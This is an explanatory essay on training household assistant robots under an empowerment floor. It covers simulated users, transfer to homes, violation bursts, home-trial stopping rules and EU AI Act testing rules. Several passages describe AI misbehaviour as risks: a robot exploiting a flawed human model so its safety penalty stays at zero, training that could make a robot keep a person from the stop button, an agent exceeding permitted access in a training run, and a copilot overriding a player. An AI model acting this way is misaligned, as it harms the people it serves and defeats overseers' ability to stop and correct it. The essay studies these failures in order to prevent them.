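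The cost signal in a benchmark is also exact. The simulator tracks the position of every object, so the robot receives a cost as soon as it enters a forbidden circle. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) note in *TraCeS* that safe learning methods typically assume a known cost at each step and a known threshold. An empowerment floor has neither a perfect sensor nor an obvious boundary. Suppose an estimator detects only 80% of the steps below the floor and records a cost rate of 0.022, which meets Safety Gym's target. The true rate is 0.0275, which exceeds it. Over 10 million steps, the estimator misses 55,000 violations, and training tends to steer the robot towards violations that go undetected.

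*TraCeS* learns from much coarser information. Someone labels a whole session, or the session up to some point, as acceptable or not. If the session was acceptable up to step 20 but not up to step 40, the violation began between steps 21 and 40. A network learns to estimate how much each step contributed, and ordinary constrained training can use these estimates as costs. In a home, a resident might say each evening whether the robot had got in her way too much that day, without measuring anything in bits.

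Low and colleagues tested this method on 12 benchmark tasks and report that it reliably learned policies that met the constraint. In the main tests, however, they generated the labels from the simulator's true costs. They also tried noisy labels and ran a small study with human feedback, but a resident's mistakes are unlikely to be random. She can report only the obstructions she runs into, so she would probably call a day acceptable if the robot blocked her way only while she slept.

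## Training first on simulated people or recorded behaviour

In the corridor example, the household robot blocked the person's way in 1,200 sessions before its multiplier rose far enough to stop it. If a computer program plays the person, nobody loses anything. The designer can also run the sessions overnight and reopen a door that the robot has permanently locked. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that Lagrangian methods give no such protection when they train in the real world.

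But once the robot leaves the simulator, it may treat real people worse than it treated simulated ones, or start violating the floor again as soon as it resumes learning. In this section, a violation is one step spent below the floor, except where a study counts sessions or compares a policy's average cost with a limit.

### From a human model to a home

The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a human model. A programmed model follows rules, such as walking to a goal by the shortest open path. A learned model imitates recordings of people.
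2. Train the assistant with that model until its final policy complies.
3. Vary the model and train again. The variants can walk slowly, forget where doors are, or never ask the robot to move. Each variant gets its own cost and limit, for the same reason that each member of a household does.
4. Test the policy, without further updates, on models that played no part in training.
5. Move the policy into the home.

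Testing a policy on a few held-out models of people gives limited assurance. If the policy stays above the floor with all 20 models tested, the true share of models it would fail could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 models. The bound applies to real people only if the models are as representative of them as a random sample would be, which nobody can check inside the simulator.

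### Assistants trained with simulated partners

Published work on assistants covers parts of this procedure. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues trained their Overcooked assistant with a neural-network partner that had learned by imitating recorded play (behavioural cloning). The partner cooked, while the assistant carried ingredients and dishes around the kitchen.

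In a cramped kitchen, the pair averaged a score of 91 with the trained assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, and 5 with one that used Du and colleagues' older estimate of empowerment. So an assistant that optimises a bad estimate of someone's control can be a far worse partner than one that acts at random.

Myers and colleagues also prove that raising effective empowerment over a long enough horizon raises a lower bound on how well the person does by her own standards. The proof assumes that she favours better actions according to a fixed exponential rule, that her possible goals are spread evenly over all situations, and that she can reach any situation given enough time. A resident with a few firm habits fits these assumptions poorly. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the assistant with real people, who may behave differently from the simulated partner.

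*MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) comes closer to training under a floor. It trains a tutor that is rewarded for keeping a simulated student engaged. A mask stops the tutor from offering a lesson until the student has mastered its prerequisites, and Lagrange multipliers limit other unwanted outcomes, such as engagement without learning. As with an empowerment floor, the tutor's allowed actions depend on the state of the person it serves.

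In the simplest test, the tutor makes one choice per session. It can entertain the student without teaching, which earns 1 but breaks the constraint, or it can teach, which earns 0.6 and satisfies the constraint. Across 10 seeds, the unconstrained tutor ended with an average return of 0.999 and the constrained tutor with 0.600. After an initial burst, the constrained tutor's violations stayed near zero, and it broke the constraint in 0.07% of the last 1,000 of its 20,000 sessions.

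This is the pattern a designer hopes for, since the early violations affected a simulated student. The 40% loss of reward is a poor guide to how much reward safety would sacrifice elsewhere, because Olukola and Rahimi set the reward for teaching at 0.6 themselves. A more useful result is that when they trained a tutor without the constraint and filtered its actions only afterwards, its return fell to 0.0005, because it had never learned to teach. A designer who trains a robot in simulation without the constraint and adds a filter only at deployment may likewise get a robot that does nothing useful.

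The constrained tutor did less well in the harder tests. With five lessons in a chain, it still chose the harmful action with an average probability of 0.304, which varied widely between seeds. With 25 topics and a neural network, 8 of 10 seeds met all the limits. In environments built from the logs of two real teaching platforms, 20% of seeds met them on one platform and none did on the other. Those limits were also lenient. A tutor could pass with 99% of the unconstrained tutor's cost, because each limit was 90% of that cost with a 10% tolerance on top.

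On data from one platform, the unconstrained tutor's return and costs are oddly the same as in an earlier, purely simulated environment, apart from rounding. Either someone copied the wrong figures, or the platform's logs hardly affected how the simulated students behaved. No live students took part, so the study doesn't show how the tutor would treat them.

### Learning from recorded behaviour

Recordings can also replace the simulated person. In offline reinforcement learning, the assistant learns from a fixed set of past sessions and takes no actions of its own until training ends. According to *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), work that adds safety constraints to this approach aims for zero violations during training. Offline learning makes this easy in one sense, because a robot that does not act during training cannot block anyone's corridor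 in that time.

The difficulty comes after training, when the robot meets situations that the recordings don't cover. *SaFormer* (2023) reports that purely offline training hardly ever met cost limits stricter than those in its data. For an empowerment floor, the recordings also don't show how people react when a robot stops in their way, unless those people already lived with a similar robot.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, avoid part of this problem by working with text. Their assistant suggests code while a programmer types. To train it, they take a recorded program, cut it at a random point, and use a language model to estimate how predictable the rest is. They keep the longest continuation that satisfies

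$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\text{continuation} \mid \text{text so far}) < \eta,$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability and $\eta$ is a threshold. The assistant learns to write that much and then stop. A programmer has little influence over the future while typing something anyone could have predicted, so the assistant can type it and leave the real decisions to her.

The recorded behaviour came from a language model, Gemma-3-27B, which wrote the 4,138 training programs and also played the programmer in the main simulated test. In that test, the method raised the programmer's success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning. The method also beat the baselines on success rate when a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the programmer, which is a small version of testing on a held-out human model.

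Ellis and colleagues then ran a blinded study with 18 real programmers, 78% of whom said they preferred the empowering assistant to an untrained one whose suggestions stopped at 20 tokens (short pieces of text). The programmers accepted 8.08% of the empowering assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted from the empowering assistant. They rated its suggestions more relevant 61% of the time, but with so few people this could be chance.

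So an assistant trained without any human interaction helped real people, but the threshold used in simulation did not carry over. The simulated comparison used $\eta = 0.32$, which allows a continuation only if its probability is above 80%. People in a pilot study tended to prefer $\eta = 4$, which allows any continuation above about 6%, and Ellis and colleagues used that value in the main study. The threshold is the part of the method most like a floor, and they needed real people to set it.

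### When the human model is wrong

A wrong human model does more damage under an empowerment floor than under most other constraints. A robot that learned to avoid collisions with an unrealistic simulated person will still detect a collision with a real one. But it has no sensor for empowerment, which it computes from a model of what the person can do or would do, often the same model that stood in for the person during training.

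Suppose the corridor has a second exit, through a utility room whose door looks like a cupboard. The simulated person plans her routes on the floor plan, so she always finds it. The real person has lived there for a month and never opened that door. The floor is 2 bits, and the robot parks in the corridor for 200 steps:

| | Simulated person | Real person |
|---|---|---|
| Places she can reach | 6 | 2 |
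| Empowerment | 2.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Shortfall at each step | 0 | 1 bit |
| Total cost of parking | 0 | 200 bit-steps |

During training, when the robot parks in the way, the simulated person walks round through the utility room. The robot incurs no penalty for parking there, so it learns to do so whenever this helps with a chore. After the move, it still computes the person's empowerment as 2.58 bits, although the real person is standing in front of it with nowhere to go. Multipliers, trust regions and filters all depend on that figure, so none of them responds, and the designer's plot of the penalty stays at zero.

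A safety margin doesn't help much. A margin of 0.5 bits raises the required reading to 2.5 bits, and the reading of 2.58 bits still passes. A margin covering the whole error of 1.58 bits would raise the requirement to 3.58 bits, but she never has more than 3.

Varied models help, provided at least one represents a person who doesn't know about the door and that model has its own limit. If two of 20 models represent such people and each falls 1 bit short, the average shortfall across all 20 is 0.1 bits, which a shared limit may well allow.

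The designer can also keep the training partner separate from the measure of harm by checking the model against what the real person does. If the model predicts that she will leave through the utility room whenever the corridor is blocked, a handful of occasions when she turns back are enough to reject it. It would be kinder to test this by blocking the corridor with a chair before the robot arrives. In this case, showing her the utility room door is an easy fix.

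Tests with random measurement error do not cover this kind of mistake. When Olukola and Rahimi added random noise to their tutor's estimates of what the student knew, the tutor's return fell by less than 0.4%. But they added the noise only after training, and it was as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it. A model that always finds the second exit is wrong in the same direction every time, and the robot has learned to exploit that error.

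### How closely simulated users match people

Ray and colleagues doubted in 2019 that simulated people would be good enough. Most successes of reinforcement learning until then had come from simulators, where an agent's mistakes harm nobody. Because human interaction is hard to simulate, Ray and colleagues expected developers to move to training directly in the real world for tasks centred on people. That was one of their main reasons for studying violations during training.

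Language models have since made simulated users cheap, and developers now widely use them to test assistants and sometimes to train them. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined whether simulated users behave like people by comparing 31 simulators with 451 real people. Both groups used the same AI agent for the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order.

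They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, its ratings of the agent and the agent's success rate matched those of real people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The differences in behaviour were mostly in the agent's favour:

- People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o.
- GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people.
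- Simulators tended to give all the relevant details at once, where a person might give only a first name.
- When something went wrong, people complained more, while several simulators quietly tried another approach.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, so it failed about 1.6 times as often with people as with the most helpful simulator. Training simulators to imitate users did not eliminate the difference. Four of these simulators gave the agent a lower success rate than people did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following the task instructions, not to realism.

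For an empowerment floor, the most worrying habit of simulated people is quietly trying another approach when something blocks them. A simulated resident who does this will walk around a parked robot without comment, so the robot never learns what to do when someone gives up or gets angry.

Simulated users also rate agents more favourably than people do. GPT-5.1's rating of how human the agent seemed was higher than people's by 55% of the scale, and its overall rating was higher by 18% of the scale. If a designer used a simulated resident to judge each evening whether the robot got in her way, it would probably report too few problems.

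When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the differences they had found, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 in a small test of 50 tasks. Newer language models may do better, but within most model families, more capable models were not reliably more like people. Zhou and colleagues also argue that agreement between several simulators is not enough, because the simulators may share the same faults.

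The study is limited because its participants acted out assigned tasks, most were English speakers in the United States, and none had to get past a robot in a corridor. A model of how people move about their homes could therefore be better or worse than these. Still, Ray and colleagues were right about the difficulty, though they did not foresee that simulated people would be so convenient that developers would keep using them anyway.

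Zhou and colleagues suggest a reasonable compromise in which developers run broad comparisons in simulation, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. Developers should use one set of human recordings to improve the simulator and a different set to test it.

### The second burst of violations

A robot that complied with the floor in simulation can start violating it again when it resumes learning in a home. If the designer transfers the policy from the corridor example but resets the multiplier to zero, the real person goes through the same 1,200 blocked sessions that training in simulation was meant to spare her.

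Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, measured such bursts in simulated robots. They first trained each policy on recorded data and then let it continue learning by trial and error, with a cost limit of 20 and five seeds per task. Plain fine-tuning here means continuing directly from the trained policy and its value estimates. Marvel is their own method. These are average costs per session:

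| Task and offline method | Before learning resumes | Plain fine-tuning, a fifth of the way through | Marvel, a fifth of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, CPQ | 17 | 180.5 | 19.2 |
| CarCircle, CPQ | 14 | 71.1 | 18.8 |
| BallCircle, CPQ | 11 | 0 | 19.2 |
| BallCircle, BEAR-lag | 19 | 101.9 | 19.2 |
| CarRun, BEAR-lag | 17 | 38.1 | 60.0 |

CPQ is the method from *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, and BEAR-lag is an offline method with a Lagrange multiplier. The HalfCheetah figure comes after 800 updates of three sessions each, or 2,400 sessions in total. CPQ produced no burst in BallCircle, but it made the robot so cautious that its reward fell from 166 to 55.

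The robots' surroundings were the same in the recordings and the new sessions. A robot that moves from a simulated person to a real one has these problems as well as any errors in the human model.

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to bad cost estimates and a badly set multiplier. Offline methods deliberately overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions, while most recorded actions have zero cost, so the robot starts out misjudging which actions are dangerous. In BallCircle, offline training with BEAR-lag produced a multiplier of about 1,500, but about 0.65 was right for the new sessions. Starting the multiplier at zero instead led to significant violations.

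Marvel re-estimates the policy's costs and rewards from the recordings before the robot acts again, then adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller that reacts more strongly when costs are far above the limit. In BallCircle, re-estimation raised the rank correlation between estimated and true costs from 0.17 to 0.83 for recorded situations, but only to 0.36, from −0.25, for random ones. It also encourages the robot to explore, which speeds up learning, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that costs may spike at first. A person in the home could therefore still experience a burst of high costs, though probably a shorter one.

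The simplest protection is to freeze the policy. In the eight comparisons in the main results, including three not in the table above, six policies were within the cost limit before learning resumed. A fifth of the way through, plain fine-tuning had pushed five of those six over it. In CarCircle, the frozen policy was better in every respect, with a reward of 265 compared with 73. But freezing also preserves mistakes. The other two policies started with costs of 39 and 72, and freezing would have kept them there. A frozen robot also can't learn that this resident never uses the utility room.

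If the robot has to keep learning, making small updates and checking the cost after each one can limit the damage. But small updates based on bad cost estimates still change its behaviour in the wrong direction, only more slowly, so the designer should correct the estimates first.

The limit in simulation should also be stricter than the real one. *SaFormer* has the agent aim below the required limits while it gathers new experience after offline training, and 200 new sessions were enough to meet all the limits in one set of tests. The margin needed depends on how much worse the robot does with people than in simulation. If violations rose by a factor of 1.6, as failures did in the customer-service study, a robot would have to train to a limit of about 12 to stay within 20 at home. Several of Marvel's policies finished at 19 or 20, which leaves almost no room for a person who differs from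 the model.

Varied human models should also help, because the robot will have met more kinds of behaviour before it meets a real person. There is little evidence for this yet. Ellis and colleagues tried a second simulated programmer but had no constraint to violate, and Chen and colleagues measured violations but had no real or simulated people in their tasks. Until a study measures violations with varied simulated people, a designer should choose variants that could make the floor fail, such as a resident who doesn't know the back way out, rather than only adding random variation to a person who always finds it.

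## Training with real people

However varied the simulated people are, the robot must eventually learn with a real person for the first time. We can reasonably call this safe if any harm will be brief and reversible, everyone exposed to it has agreed to it, and there is a fixed limit on what each person can lose. A robot that might still lock a door permanently doesn't meet these conditions, even if it would do so only once in a thousand sessions.

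In this section, a violation is a session in which a person falls below her floor for at least one step.

### A copilot that learned while people played

The clearest example of live training with an empowerment objective is the lunar lander study by Du and colleagues. A player tries to land a simulated spacecraft between two flags, using one main thruster and two side thrusters. A copilot, which has no data on where the flags are, stores the player's last 20 commands. It overrides a command when it predicts that a different one would do clearly better.

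After an ethics board approved the study, Du and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 21 to 49. Each person practised for 25 episodes and then played 50 with each of two copilots. One copilot was rewarded only for performance in the game, and the other also received a small bonus based on the variance measure used as a proxy for empowerment. The researchers didn't tell players how the copilots differed, and they varied the order of the copilots so that practice would not favour either one. Both copilots had already trained for 500 episodes with a simulated pilot that repeated its previous action 85% of the time, and they continued training while each person played.

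People landed successfully in 33% of episodes with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other copilot, a highly significant difference. About 1,500 of the 2,000 live episodes were failed landings. Players gave the empowerment copilot an average of 4.7 out of 7 for leaving them sufficient control, compared with 3.6 for the other, but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Players commented that the empowerment copilot steadied the craft but reduced their control over the side thrusters somewhat. On their project page, Du and colleagues say the other copilot sporadically took too much control and crashed the craft against the player's commands.

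No one was hurt, because the craft existed only on a screen. Every episode started afresh, and players who lost control of the craft kept full control of their real surroundings. The same record on a real wheelchair would be unacceptable, and Du and colleagues call for safety procedures and strict certification before anyone uses the method in the real world. One reviewer of their paper asked how a wheelchair would act if it used their measure of control. Using a pedestrian crossing nearly always ends on the other side of the road, while crossing elsewhere can end in many ways, so a wheelchair that measures control by the variety of possible outcomes might avoid the crossing and drive into traffic.

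It is also unclear whether the live training changed the copilots. Another reviewer doubted that 50 episodes could teach much to a copilot that had already trained for 500. A comparison with frozen copilots would have settled this. Players tended to agree that the copilot improved over time, but they were probably also getting better at the game, which would feel much the same.

Tests with the simulated pilot poorly predicted the results with real people. In simulation, the best landing rate was 37.3% with the bonus and 38.4% without it, so a designer who relied on those tests could have dropped a bonus that nearly doubled real people's success.

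### Live users at a safe distance

A short search found no study that trained an assistive robot with live users and counted how often it took control away from them while it learned, though one may exist. In the driving and Atari studies described earlier, real people supervised the agent and researchers counted the harm, but all of it was simulated. Ellis and colleagues tested their coding assistant on people only after it had finished training on text.

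Other studies involve people while exposing them to little risk. In *Assistive VR Gym* (2020), eight able-bodied people wore virtual reality headsets for 16 trials each with simulated robots, across four assistive tasks. The study compared policies trained on two versions of a simulated person and checked how each version's movements differed from the participants'. Because a simulated robot can't touch people and they can take off the headset, a designer could use the same setup to see what they do when a robot parks in front of them.

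Keeping people physically away from the robot can also protect them. In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021), two men with disabilities who need help eating operated a robot arm on a university campus from their own homes. The researchers chose this setup because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but it also kept the moving fork away from the men's faces. The results followed the same trends as those of an earlier study with non-disabled people.

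*SARI* (2022) tested a robot arm that learns to help with tasks its user repeats. The tests followed a sensible order, starting with simulated users, then non-disabled people operating real arms, and finally a pilot study with one disabled adult who regularly uses such an arm.

These studies measure how well a person and a robot do a task, for example by how far the fork is from the food. A home trial also has to record how much control each person loses, and run much longer, because a few hours in a headset can't show how someone lives with a robot after three months.

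### A procedure for a home trial

1. List everyone the robot could affect, including children, other residents and visitors. The bystanders in Yang and colleagues' simulations lost control because of assistants that were helping somebody else.
2. Explain the risks in terms of daily life and ask each person for consent. Few people could agree to "10 bit-steps" and know what they meant, but they can agree to a robot that may stand in their way for ten seconds a session while it learns. When a visitor arrives who has not agreed, the robot should switch to its safe starting policy until she leaves.
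3. Measure how each person uses the home before the robot arrives.
4. Set a limit on each person's shortfall, and another on the average across people.
5. Write the stopping rule before the first session, and let someone outside the development team apply it.
6. Give each person a way to end the session at any time, without giving a reason.
7. Record the state of the home before each session and undo any lasting change afterwards.

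Consent is only free if refusing is a realistic option. Someone who relies on the robot for her meals needs another source of help before she can say no.

On its own, the average limit in step 4 could let the robot confine one person in 39, as calculated earlier. The personal limits prevent that, but without the average limit the robot could take everyone close to their personal limit every day.

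A personal limit must also leave room for the robot to get out of the way. Let $C_h$ be the shortfall that person $h$ has accumulated in this session, $B_h$ her limit, and $k$ the number of steps the robot needs to reach a harmless spot. With a 2-bit floor she can lose at most 2 bits per step, so the robot may take another learning step only if

$$C_h + 2(1+k) \le B_h.$$

With a limit of 10 bit-steps and a three-step retreat, the robot must start to retreat once a person's total loss exceeds 2 bit-steps, because if it waited until the total was 10, she could lose another 6 during the retreat. Each person also needs a limit for the whole trial, because 10 bit-steps a session adds up to 900 over 90 sessions.

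A stopping rule should allow for a few chance violations but still catch a robot that commits too many. Suppose participants have agreed to brief violations in up to 1% of sessions, and the rule stops the trial at the third violation within the first 100 sessions. If sessions are independent and the robot's true violation rate is 1%, the rule has about an 8% chance of stopping the trial by mistake. At a true rate of 5%, it stops the trial about 88% of the time. For a lasting harm, such as a door that stays locked, one violation should stop the trial for everyone.

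The same issue arises in training the largest AI systems. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent exceeded its permitted access. It then argued that frontier training should not continue without safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

The button that ends a session should send the robot to a harmless spot instead of cutting its power, and there should be a way to push the robot aside if that fails. The button should be on a wristband, because someone shut in a bedroom can't reach a button in the hall. Pressing it shouldn't reduce the robot's reward, since training could then make the robot more likely to keep the person from the button. The designer could prevent this by crediting the robot with the reward it could have expected from the rest of the session. An early end should still count as a violation under the stopping rule,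 even if the estimator showed no shortfall, because the person may have noticed something the estimator missed.

Photographs and logs let people put back furniture, reopen doors and restore settings. A software assistant can keep copies of deleted files and delay sending messages. The robot should be unable to make a change that nobody can undo.

When someone withdraws, the designer can delete her recordings, but a policy trained on them still reflects them. If the designer keeps a copy of the policy from before she joined, he can remove her influence completely by restoring it, but this also discards everything the robot has learned since.

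### How much a clean record proves

If a robot violates the floor in a share $p$ of sessions, and sessions are independent, the chance of $n$ sessions in a row without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, a clean record rules out any rate that would produce it less than 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. This is how much testing different claims require in a trial with 20 homes and one session a day in each:

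| Claim about the violation rate | Clean sessions needed | Length of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10% | 30 | 2 days |
| At most 1% | 300 | 15 days |
| At most 0.1% | 3,000 | 5 months |
| At most 0.01% | 30,000 | 4 years |

A robot with a true violation rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the claimed 0.1%, still has about a 26% chance of failing such a test by committing at least one violation in 3,000 sessions. The designer can decide in advance to allow one violation, but the test then needs about 4,700 sessions, or about 6,300 if two are allowed. This only works if nobody changes the robot after a violation.

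If the designer fixes the robot after each failed test and tries again, a version can eventually pass by chance. A version with a true failure rate of 0.1% per session has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 sessions without a failure. If the designer tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Anyone judging the result therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

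Undetected violations also weaken the evidence. If the estimator catches only 80% of violations, supporting a claim that they occur in at most 0.1% of sessions takes 3,750 sessions with no detected violation.

The most doubtful assumption is that sessions are independent. Sessions in the same home involve the same person, doors and habits. If the robot treats a resident well on Monday, it will probably treat her well on Tuesday, so the second session adds little evidence. Five months in 20 homes gives 3,000 sessions but only 20 households. If none of them has a violation, the upper bound on the share of all households that would have one over the same period is 14%, the same as in a test on 20 simulated people. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 households, chosen at random from the homes where the robot will eventually be used. Volunteers for robot trials are unlikely to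 be typical of those households.

### Frozen versions and continuous learning

Each update makes a new policy, and the earlier sessions without violations tested only the old one. Suppose a robot learns continuously, with an update every 100 sessions, and completes 3,000 sessions without a violation. It has used 30 policies by then, and the record bounds their average violation rate at about 0.1%. But the latest policy has had only 100 sessions, which bounds its own rate at about 3%, and the policy that people will use next has had no sessions at all.

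Evidence from the old policy applies to a new one only if the two policies behave almost identically. Suppose an update changes the robot's choice at one step in 100,000. About 1% of 1,000-step sessions will then include a changed choice. In the worst case, all of those sessions contain a violation, so the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. To keep the bound at 0.2%, the update could change only one choice in a million. Most small updates do much less harm than this worst case, but the earlier sessions can't show whether a particular update is one of them.

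The alternative is to train the assistant between trials and test frozen versions in stages. The designer collects data from one version, trains the next on that data and in simulation, and freezes it before anyone uses it. The frozen version first goes to a few homes with an observer present, then to more homes as it runs longer without incident.

Suppose an update produces a version that violates the floor in 5% of sessions. If 100 homes receive it at once, about five people will experience a violation on the first day. If five homes receive it first and the trial stops at the first violation, usually only one person will. This version has about a 5% chance of getting through 12 days in the five homes without a violation.

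Staged testing is slow. With 100 homes, each version needs 30 days to reach 3,000 sessions, so the designer can release at most 12 versions a year. Continuous learning could make that many updates in an afternoon. It can also adapt to one resident, such as the woman who never uses the utility room. Under staged testing, she has to wait for the next version.

A robot can adapt to a person sooner if the designer limits what it may change. For example, it could add places to a list of spots where it must not park, provided that the trial has already tested the spots it still uses. The designer can also let the robot's policy keep learning behind a fixed filter that blocks harmful actions. The designer then needs evidence that the filter works, and should test it with a policy built to propose harmful actions, because a well-behaved policy rarely proposes anything the filter would block.

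If a product has to learn continuously, the designer should at least keep the previous policy ready to restore and try every update in one home before the others. Some homes should keep a frozen version throughout, because otherwise the designer can't tell whether a rise in violations comes from the updates or from the season.

### People who change while the robot stays the same

Freezing the policy doesn't freeze the person, and her empowerment can drift without any update. Suppose a resident starts out using all eight places in her home equally often, so her effective empowerment is 3 bits. The robot often gets in her way in the evenings, and after a month she has mostly given up going anywhere but the kitchen. She now goes there 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly among the other seven places:

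$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 \;-\; 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{7} \approx 0.75 \text{ bits}.$$

That is below a 2-bit floor. But her maximum empowerment is still 3 bits because every door is open, so a designer who measures only what she could do would not notice that she had fallen below the floor.

The designer should therefore record both numbers, but a gap between them has more than one explanation. She may have given up on using the other rooms, or she may have a new interest, such as baking, that keeps her in one room. The obvious test is to ask her, and another is to remove the robot for a week. If she starts using the other rooms again, the robot was probably the reason she stopped. If she doesn't, the cause could be a lasting habit or something unrelated to the robot, and comparing her home with homes that have no robot can help to tell which.

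Dependence is harder to notice because the person is satisfied. Suppose the robot fetches whatever she wants from all eight places, and after a year without climbing the stairs she can reach only three of them herself. If the robot breaks down, she immediately drops from 3 bits of empowerment to $\log_2 3$, about 1.6 bits, which is below the floor.

Dependence can also lower the floor. The cost defined earlier for harm that the robot causes uses a lower floor for anyone who could not reach the usual one without the robot. If the designer regularly updates the model of what she can do alone, her floor falls from 2 bits to 1.6 as she loses the ability to climb the stairs. The robot could then leave her with only 1.6 bits without incurring this cost. The designer should instead keep using what she could do alone before the trial, even though this will sometimes count the effects of an illness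 as harm the robot caused. Regular days without the robot would show the decline sooner and give her some practice.

The lunar lander study was too short to show dependence, but the reviewer who doubted the live training also warned that an overly aggressive assistant may change how people behave, and that someone who can adjust its aggressiveness could use it to manipulate them. In a home trial, the person who sets the robot's limits should therefore not benefit if residents use it more.

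### Consent and the rules on real-world testing

Universities usually require an ethics board to review research on people before it starts. The board checks that the risks are reasonable and that participants understand them. Companies testing their own products may not need such a review, depending on the country and the type of research.

The European Union's AI Act regulates how high-risk AI systems are tested in real-world conditions before they go on the market. Article 60 originally let developers do this outside an official sandbox (a test programme that an authority supervises) only for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and education. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended Article 60 to AI in several kinds of regulated products, including medical devices. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments came into force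 on 27 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* says the new testing provisions began to apply on 2 August.

A robot that EU law treats as machinery comes under a new Article 60a instead, because the amendments moved machinery to a different part of the Act. Each member state may choose whether to allow this testing, so a developer may be able to run a home trial in one country but not in its neighbour. A state that allows the testing must first adopt a framework and notify the European Commission, and the developer must agree a testing plan with the relevant authority.

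Some household assistants may fall outside these rules. Whether AI in a product is high-risk depends partly on whether it counts as a safety component. The amendments narrow that definition and exclude AI whose only purpose is user assistance or convenience. A cleaning robot's route planner could fit that description even though it could shut someone in her room.

Mishcon de Reya's *Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* reproduces Article 61, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged. People must freely consent before a test starts, after the developer has clearly explained its nature and aims, how long it will last, and any inconvenience it may cause. The developer must also tell them that they may refuse or withdraw without being disadvantaged, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed. The European Commission's *Recital 141* justifies these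 guarantees by the possible consequences of testing for individuals, and allows an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would make the test impossible.

The Act also limits a test to six months, which can be extended once by up to another six. A trial in 20 homes can only just reach 3,000 sessions in that time. The consent requirement covers "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate in the test, so it may not protect a visitor to the house. The procedure above is stricter on this point.

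Article 60a also lets frameworks for testing machinery omit the last condition in Article 60, that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. The frameworks must still include most of the Article 60 conditions, including informed consent and the right to withdraw. The omitted condition matters for an empowerment floor, so a developer testing a robot that moves furniture and closes doors should meet it anyway.
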